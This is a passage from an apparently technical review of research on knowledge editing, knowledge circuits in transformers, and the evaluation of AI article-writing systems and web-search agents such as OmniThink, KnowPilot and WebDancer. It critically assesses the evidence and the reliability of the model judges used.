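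The evidence supports the claim that DINM changes different parts of the computation from SFT and DPO, but it does not show that DINM removes unsafe behavior permanently. Weights changed by any of the three methods keep their values until someone changes them again. A proper test would train the edited model further, on harmless or harmful text, and check whether the unsafe answers came back. Wang and colleagues call their account a "hypothetical mechanism" and leave repeated edits for later work.

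### Finding a knowledge circuit

DINM attributes a behaviour to one layer. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, instead treat a fact as the joint product of many components. They describe the model as a graph whose nodes are the input, every attention head, every feed-forward block and the output. The connections exist because each component adds its result to a shared running total, the residual stream:

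R_ℓ = R_{ℓ−1} + Σⱼ A_{ℓ,j} + M_ℓ

Here R_ℓ is the total after layer ℓ, A_{ℓ,j} is the output of head j in that layer, and M_ℓ is the output of its feed-forward block. Later components take this sum as input, so you can cut the connection between two components by setting the earlier one's term to zero only in the later one's input.

To find the circuit for a kind of fact, such as countries and their languages, a program goes through the connections and cuts each in turn. It scores the connection e by the damage to the right answer o:

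S(e) = log P(o) − log P_{without e}(o)

If the score is below a threshold, the program permanently deletes the connection. With a threshold of 0.01, this happens when cutting the connection lowers the answer's probability by less than about 1% of its value, for example from 50% to 49.6%. The remaining connections form the circuit. The search took one to two days for each kind of knowledge in GPT-2 medium.

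The circuits that Yao and colleagues report for GPT-2 medium have between 92 and 573 connections, less than a tenth of the graph. They counted a prediction as correct if the right answer was among the ten most likely next words. On the facts used to build the circuits, the full model scored 98% and the circuits alone scored 73%. Random circuits of the same size scored zero on new facts of the same kind, so the circuits' performance depended on which connections the search selected.

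On those new facts, the circuits averaged 47% and the full model 44%. Yao and colleagues suggest that removing the other components removed noise. However, the results varied widely by type of fact. For the colour inside a fruit, the score fell from 93% with the full model to 13% with the circuit. For countries' languages, it rose from 16% to 75%, but the 16% is hard to reconcile with the appendix, according to which the full model got all 24 country-language facts right. The gains on new facts are therefore weak evidence that a circuit can outperform the whole model.

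### The route of one fact

When GPT-2 medium processes the prompt "The official language of France is", head 13 in layer 14 attends to the words for the relation and produces words such as "language". Yao and colleagues call this a relation head. Head 7 in the same layer is a mover head, which carries information from "France" to the last position in the prompt, where the model predicts the next word. Its output already points to "French". The feed-forward block in layer 17 combines these signals, making "French" the most likely next word, and later heads increase its probability further.

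Experiments that removed heads support these roles. Without the mover head, "Italian", "English" and "Spanish" became more likely, so the model still favoured languages but no longer matched them to the country. Without the relation head, it favoured uninformative words such as "a" and "that". Another relation head, in layer 7, appears in the circuits for both official languages and official currencies, so at least some heads are used for more than one kind of fact.

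### Edits, errors and examples

The same analysis shows how editing methods differ inside the model. Yao and colleagues edited the model to output Intel as the creator of the Platform Controller Hub. Before the edit, a mover head in layer 15 picked up the word "controller". After ROME, the same head picked up "Intel", which ROME had placed at the subject's position. After FT-M, the fine-tuning method that did best in the *Comprehensive Study*, the edited block added "Intel" so strongly that it overrode later steps. With both methods, the model then also attributed Windows Server to Intel, which is a failure of locality as the editing benchmarks define it.

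Another case concerns questions that build on an edited fact. After an edit changed the designer Thierry Mugler's home country from France to China, the model answered "China" even when asked for that country's capital or currency. The mover head, which had extracted the final answer before the edit, now extracted the edited word. Even before the edit, the model may not have reasoned in steps. In some cases it gave the same answer when the researchers deleted "the home country of" from the question.

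In the paper's example of a hallucination, the model gave Malaysia's currency as "Malaysian" instead of "Ringgit". Both answers built up in the early layers, and a mover head in layer 15 then selected the wrong one. This plausibly explains one error but doesn't show how often errors arise this way. *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025) later applied circuits to a related kind of error, in which common knowledge crowds out rarer knowledge.

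The finding on in-context examples has better support because it includes a control. When a prompt included a worked example, the circuit gained new heads that attended to the example. For comparative adjectives, removing these heads cut the score from 62.2 to 32.6, while removing random heads cut it only to 58.2. The other four tasks showed the same pattern.

### Does location guide editing?

ROME and DINM both assume that you should find the right place in a model before editing it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption with 652 facts that GPT-J knew. For each fact, it compared how strongly ROME's tracing method pointed to a layer with how well an edit worked there. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in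 edit success, and adding the tracing results raised that to only 94.8%.

One reason for the weak relationship is that ROME scored above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, which left little variation to explain. But this also counts against the assumption, because it means ROME can overwrite a fact in layers where tracing finds little sign of it. They found a clearer link in only one variant of the task, which made the model give a true answer despite noise in the subject's name. Even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

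DINM's results show that the choice of layer matters. Editing layer 1 of Mistral instead of layer 32 reduced the average safety score from 96.6% to 67.9%, and editing layers 15 and 31 gave 76.7% and 77.6%. Hase and colleagues also found that the layer matters, but they object to using tracing to choose it. DINM's results don't refute that objection, because its rule chose layer 32 for every Mistral prompt, and a fixed instruction to edit the last layer would have worked just as well.

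Circuits have been more useful for explaining why edits fail. *CaKE* (Yao, Fang et al., 2025), a follow-up without Xi, studied two-step questions such as "What is the capital of Dostoyevsky's country of citizenship?" Early layers work out "Russia", middle layers carry it to the last position, and later layers find "Moscow". ROME changes early layers, so the model can miss an edit needed in the second step, while WISE changes late layers, so the model can miss an edit needed in the first.

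CaKE therefore makes changes throughout the model instead of picking a layer. It generates small puzzles that require the new fact at different stages, such as finding the page of an imaginary book on which a person's country appears, and trains the model on them with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices. On one version of MQuAKE, a test of multi-step questions about edited facts, the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3 scored 57.3% with CaKE, 17.6% with ROME and 27.6% with LoRA trained on the bare facts. Scores on general tests barely changed. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the circuit analysis, because practice in using a fact might help regardless of the theory behind the exercises.

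*KLOD* (2026) changes the fine-tuning objective so that making the new answer more likely disturbs the model's other predictions less. It also doesn't search for where the fact is stored. On present evidence, finding where a fact is stored is a poor guide to where to edit, though knowing how the model uses the fact can help in choosing what to train.

### From small models to larger ones

The original circuits came from GPT-2 medium, GPT-2 large and TinyLLaMA, none with more than about 1.1 billion parameters. Even among these small models, the GPT-2 models build up an answer gradually over many layers, while in TinyLLaMA it emerges sharply within a few. A map of particular heads in one model is therefore of little use for understanding another. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, also reports that Anthropic's team has shifted from seeking full accounts of large models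 towards work likely to help AI safety within 18 months.

Ou, Yao and colleagues wrote another follow-up without Xi, *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025). They tracked how circuits developed as models of up to 1.3 billion parameters learned invented biographies. They measured how evenly importance was spread over a circuit's connections, using the entropy H = −Σ P(e) log P(e), where P(e) is one connection's share of the total importance. Entropy fell quickly at first and then more slowly, which they interpret as a circuit forming and then improving. Circuits with wiring from after the slowdown eventually performed 54% better, on average, than those with earlier wiring. The middle and later layers learned to extract facts before the lower layers developed richer descriptions of the subjects. The models also learned more easily about people they already knew something about.

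Ou and colleagues kept 20,000 connections in GPT-2 medium to preserve at least 70% of its performance, far more than the few hundred in the 2024 circuits. They used different facts and a different search method, so the size of a circuit depends partly on how researchers find it.

CaKE gives the best evidence that the general pattern carries over. Replacing the internal representation of the intermediate answer, such as "France" with "China", changed the final answer to match in 85% of cases in the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3 and 97% in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Replacing the relation, such as "currency" with "capital", worked only about 55% of the time in both models, so that part of the account is less certain. For the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-3, the researchers report editing results but no such replacements. LoRA on the bare facts reached 53.2% on that model and CaKE reached 65.4%,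 which reduced CaKE's lead from about 30 points to 12.

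## Testing systems that search and write

In the later papers, Xi and various co-authors tested complete systems rather than single edits or parts of a model. There is no single correct way to write an article on a broad topic, so they scored the finished text, mainly by having another model grade it. The value of the results depends on how reliable those grades are.

### How OmniThink builds an article

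Xi and colleagues designed OmniThink to make machine-written articles less repetitive. Their example is an article by an earlier system, STORM, on the protein-structure prediction program AlphaFold, which says several times that DeepMind developed AlphaFold. In STORM, a model generates questions about a topic from several points of view and then writes from the answers. Its successor, Co-STORM, turns this into a round-table discussion that a user can join. Xi and colleagues blame the repetition on searches that return too few new facts and on models that fail to organise the facts they have.

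OmniThink relies on prompts alone and doesn't train the model. It works as follows:

1. It searches the web for the topic and takes five pages per query. These pages become the root of an "information tree".
2. The model condenses them into a "conceptual pool", a running summary of what it has learned.
3. In the expansion step, the model looks at each end point of the tree alongside the pool and decides whether it needs more detail. If so, the model proposes subtopics and search terms, and the new results become branches.
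4. In the reflection step, the model extracts the main points from the new branches and merges them into the pool.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the tree reaches a set depth or the model judges that it has enough material.
6. The model drafts an outline from the topic alone, then revises it using the pool.
7. It writes all the sections in parallel. For each one, the system finds the three pages in the tree closest in meaning to the section's headings, and the model writes from those pages with citations.
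8. The system joins the sections, and the model goes through the whole draft to remove repetition.

The pool lets early results shape later searches. Suppose the topic is tidal power and the first pages mention that turbines can injure fish. That point enters the pool, and the next round might search for turbine designs that are safer for fish. Plain retrieval-augmented generation would search only for the original topic. The final clean-up is necessary because the model writes each section without access to the others, so two sections may well introduce the same fact.

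### Knowledge density

To measure repetition, Xi and colleagues proposed knowledge density, the number of distinct facts in a text divided by its length:

KD = Σᵢ U(kᵢ) / L

Here kᵢ is one of the facts in the text, U(kᵢ) is 1 if the fact is new and 0 if it repeats an earlier one, and L is the length of the text. Take the invented passage "The bridge opened in 1932. It is 500 metres long." It has two facts in ten words, a density of 0.20. If the writer adds "The bridge opened in 1932" again at the end, there are still two distinct facts but now fifteen words, and the density falls to 0.13. (The paper's scores are on a larger scale, so they can't be compared with this example.)

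To measure knowledge density, GPT-4o splits each article into single facts and removes duplicates. The splitting step comes from FActScore, which checks how many of a text's facts are true, but knowledge density doesn't include that check. A false or irrelevant statement therefore raises the score as much as a useful one.

Xi and colleagues tested whether readers like dense articles. GPT-4o wrote 500-word articles containing 20, 30, 40 or 50 facts, and three people and three models rated them. The people's average preference score rose steadily from 1.0 for 20 facts to 3.8 for 50, and the models' scores followed a similar pattern. This supports the measure for large differences, since the densest articles had two and a half times as many facts as the least dense, but the differences between writing systems were far smaller.

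### The results on WildSeek

The main test used WildSeek, a set of 100 topics in 24 domains. Each topic has a note on what the user wants to learn. The comparison included STORM, Co-STORM, plain retrieval and oRAG, a version of retrieval that works from an outline. Co-STORM ran without its human participant. Each method ran on four underlying models.

Prometheus 2, an open model built for grading text, scored each article out of 5 for relevance, breadth, depth and novelty. Because the model can read only a limited amount at once, the researchers gave it shortened versions, leaving out the references and repeatedly removing the shortest section until fewer than 2,000 words remained.

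| Underlying model | Novelty: OmniThink | Novelty: best other method | Density: OmniThink | Density: best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.31 | 4.22 (plain retrieval) | 22.31 | 22.11 (plain retrieval) |
| Qwen-Plus | 3.38 | 2.73 (Co-STORM) | 11.66 | 11.52 (Co-STORM) |
| o1-preview | 3.60 | 3.44 (plain retrieval) | 10.87 | 10.82 (STORM) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.59 | 4.47 (Co-STORM) | 11.72 | 11.66 (Co-STORM) |

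OmniThink came first in every row, but it never led the next-best method by more than about 1.2% on density. Its density lead over STORM was larger, at about 15% with GPT-4o, where STORM scored 19.33 for density and 3.80 for novelty. But plain retrieval also beat STORM on both measures, so STORM was a weak baseline here. The choice of model affected density much more than the choice of method did, as every method scored roughly twice as high with GPT-4o as with any other model. GPT-4o also did the fact-splitting, which may have raised the scores of its own prose.

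OmniThink's 0.09 novelty lead over plain retrieval with GPT-4o is also doubtful. When Prometheus 2 graded saved articles three times, OmniThink's novelty score had a variance of 0.0095, or a standard deviation of about 0.1, which is about as large as the lead. The 0.65 lead with Qwen-Plus is much harder to attribute to chance.

OmniThink searched far more widely, finding about 121 different web pages per article, compared with 17 for STORM and 10 for Co-STORM. It took 322 seconds, compared with 289 for each of the others. The extra pages made little difference to density, and they may also bring in material that has little to do with the topic. The paper's sample articles are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle any intellectual task a human can. The one written with GPT-4o ends by drawing on architectural theory, and the one written with DeepSeek-R1 moves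 from autonomous weapons to European digital policy and then to quantum computing. Xi and colleagues present them as examples of concise writing and good use of sources, but a human editor would probably cut much of both articles.

### What the parts contribute

The researchers also removed parts of the system to see what each one did. The articles scored worse without the tree's hierarchy or without reflection. Removing expansion and reflection together worsened the results on every measure, particularly novelty and the variety of pages found. That comparison is hard to interpret because a system without expansion also has much less material to write from.

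A better control gave oRAG as many web pages as OmniThink but no conceptual pool. Its articles weren't consistently better than those from ordinary oRAG, and on some measures they were worse. This supports the idea that the model needs help organising the pages.

Expansion and reflection depend on each other, so Xi and colleagues compared them indirectly. They ran each step in turn on a weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B, and kept Qwen-Plus for the rest. Weakening reflection reduced novelty more than weakening expansion did, but weakening expansion did more harm to density, breadth and depth. They also found that gains in density and variety slowed markedly as the tree grew deeper. They conclude that something other than the amount and organisation of information then limits the articles, but they don't identify it.

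### Human readers and model judges

Fifteen volunteers compared OmniThink's articles with Co-STORM's on 20 topics. All had at least an undergraduate degree, and 53% had a graduate degree. They gave OmniThink higher average scores on all four criteria, with an 11% lead on breadth. They rated about 30% of the articles as equally good.

The volunteers, however, saw only a marginal advantage in novelty for OmniThink over Co-STORM, while the model judge, Prometheus 2, had put it 11% ahead. Xi and colleagues acknowledge that automatic grading may not match human judgment. The volunteers also never compared OmniThink with plain retrieval, which had come closest to it on novelty and density with GPT-4o. The human results therefore favor OmniThink over Co-STORM, but they do not show whether readers would notice any improvement over a much simpler method.

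Newer judges have similar problems. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026) used Cohen's kappa to measure how well model judges agreed with human labels on situation reports, the briefings that aid agencies use in emergencies. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. One judge's kappa fell from 0.762 on professional reports to 0.470 on machine-written ones, while that of another judge, Gemini, fell only from 0.861 to 0.730. A judge that works well on human writing may therefore be much less dependable on machine-written text like OmniThink's.

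Human experts aren't a perfect standard either. For *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), 50 people with graduate-level training compared ten pairs of machine-written research reports. The model judge, GPT-5.5, agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, more often than two experts agreed with each other, and matched the majority on eight of the ten pairs. These results are encouraging, but they come from only ten pairs, and the 95% confidence interval for the 68% runs from 54% to 80%. Model judges can plausibly detect large differences in quality, but they are a poor basis for ranking systems that differ by a few hundredths of a point.

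### KnowPilot and personal style

Xi and colleagues name two main limits of OmniThink. It uses only text, although much of the information on the web is in images and other media, and it doesn't adapt its style to the reader, so its articles tend to sound academic. KnowPilot, from 2026, addresses the second limit.

KnowPilot starts by asking what the user wants and saves the answer in a file that sets the writer's role, style and structure. It then proposes an outline, which the user can change. For each section it searches the web and the user's own documents, and the model writes a draft. KnowPilot's main addition is a record of what the user does next:

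- direct edits, such as a rewritten sentence;
- corrective instructions, such as "Make this section more objective", with the text before and after;
- small refinements of wording in a draft the user has otherwise accepted.

KnowPilot can put relevant records into the prompt for a later task. For example, a doctor who keeps replacing informal terms with clinical ones should have to do so less often over time. The model's parameters stay the same, so KnowPilot avoids the damage that repeated edits caused in the knowledge editing tests. It can also run entirely on an organisation's own computers, which matters because the records may contain confidential material.

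The paper includes measurements as well as three case studies, from finance, medicine and industry. Xi and colleagues tested KnowPilot on WildSeek, again with Prometheus 2 as the judge. These are the results with GPT-4o. The paper labels the figures in the last column "DAG", which presumably means KnowPilot.

| Measure | Ordinary chatbot | Co-STORM | KnowPilot ("DAG") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time (lower is better) | 101.22 | 312.23 | 100.33 |
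| Outline | 4.19 | 4.41 | 4.33 |
| Content | 3.33 | 3.42 | 3.44 |
| Fluency | 3.22 | 3.55 | 3.51 |
| Structure | 3.19 | 3.40 | 3.33 |

KnowPilot took about a third as long as Co-STORM and wrote articles of similar quality, though it scored slightly lower on three of the four quality measures. With another model, Qwen3-32B, KnowPilot scored higher on outline and structure and slightly lower on content and fluency.

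None of this tests the stored edits. A test would compare KnowPilot with and without them, or a user's first task with the tenth. The paper includes neither comparison, though Xi and colleagues claim that accumulated conversations brought the writing close to the standard of domain experts. They also mention a small evaluation by experts but give no scores. KnowPilot's design for personal style is therefore plausible, but the paper doesn't show that it works. Xi and colleagues acknowledge that the system can't learn from experience until a user has supplied some, and that it may amplify one expert's biases.

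### Agents that look for information

Scoring is more reliable in the web agent papers, because their questions have short answers that a judge can compare with a reference. In *WebWalker*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can find information several clicks inside a website. Their 680 questions, in Chinese and English, draw on 1,373 pages from conference, organisation, education and game websites. In their own system, one agent chooses which link to follow, and another keeps notes and decides when there is enough to answer. With GPT-4o, this system answered 37.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 40.7% for Alibaba's Tongyi, the best commercial search system they tried.

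Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *WebDancer*, trained a model to do this kind of searching. They made easy questions harder by replacing names with descriptions that the agent must look up, collected successful searches by stronger models, and fine-tuned on those examples. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 0.1 for correct format and 0.9 for a correct answer. On the WebWalker questions, training raised the score of QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, from 24.1% to 47.9%. On GAIA, a broader test of AI assistants, the trained model scored 51.5%, well below the 67.4% of OpenAI's Deep Research. A judge model decides which answers earn the reward, so any consistent mistake it makes would affect what the agent learns.

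In *SynWorld*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had agents practise on invented tasks that need several tools and revise their written instructions for using those tools. With GPT-4-turbo, this raised the pass rate on the ToolBench test from 50.7% for a standard agent to 59.3%. An earlier paper by Fang, Qiao and Xi, *Refining Guideline Knowledge for Agent Planning Using Textgrad*, is only two pages long, according to Xi's dblp record. TextGrad improves a text, here an agent's guidelines, by using a model's written criticism to guide the revisions.

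### The 2025 scores from a 2026 viewpoint

With GPT-4o, OmniThink scored 4.71 out of 5 for breadth, but a stricter test from October 2026, *DRBench Pro*, suggests there is more room for improvement than that score indicates. The test checks reports against long lists of specific knowledge. To make these lists, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) built trees of linked topics from Wikipedia and turned each link into a yes-or-no item, such as whether a report explains how two things are related. The test has 144 research questions and 44,102 items, or about 306 per question. The agents see only the question, not the items.

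Breadth measures how many of the main directions a report covers, and depth measures how far it follows chains of related facts. The overall score for a question is their geometric mean, √(breadth × depth), so great depth can't fully make up for weak breadth. The best of 16 agents, Claude Opus 5, scored 57.0% overall and 53.1% for breadth. OpenAI's o3 Deep Research scored 49.5% overall. The judge's verdicts agreed well with human labels, with a macro-F1 of 0.893 out of 1.

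OmniThink wasn't among the 16 agents, and a grade out of 5 can't be converted into a percentage of items covered. But if much newer agents miss nearly half of the expected material, OmniThink's 4.71 for breadth probably reflects a favourable overall impression rather than near-complete coverage. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote both the questions and the items for *DRBench Pro*, which might bias the results towards a newer model from the same family.

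Coverage also doesn't measure whether a report's claims are true. *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026), a paper on the MiroThinker research agents, used 50 research questions and scored the quality of each report separately from whether web evidence supported its statements. OmniThink's evaluation had no equivalent of the second score, so its results don't show how accurate its articles are.

One result from Huang and colleagues bears on OmniThink's central idea that a system's search method matters as well as its model. Qwen3.8 Max scored 36.5% with its own web search and 47.9% in a fixed research procedure that searched a copy of Wikipedia. The procedure may have helped, but the expected answers also came from Wikipedia, which made them easier to find there.
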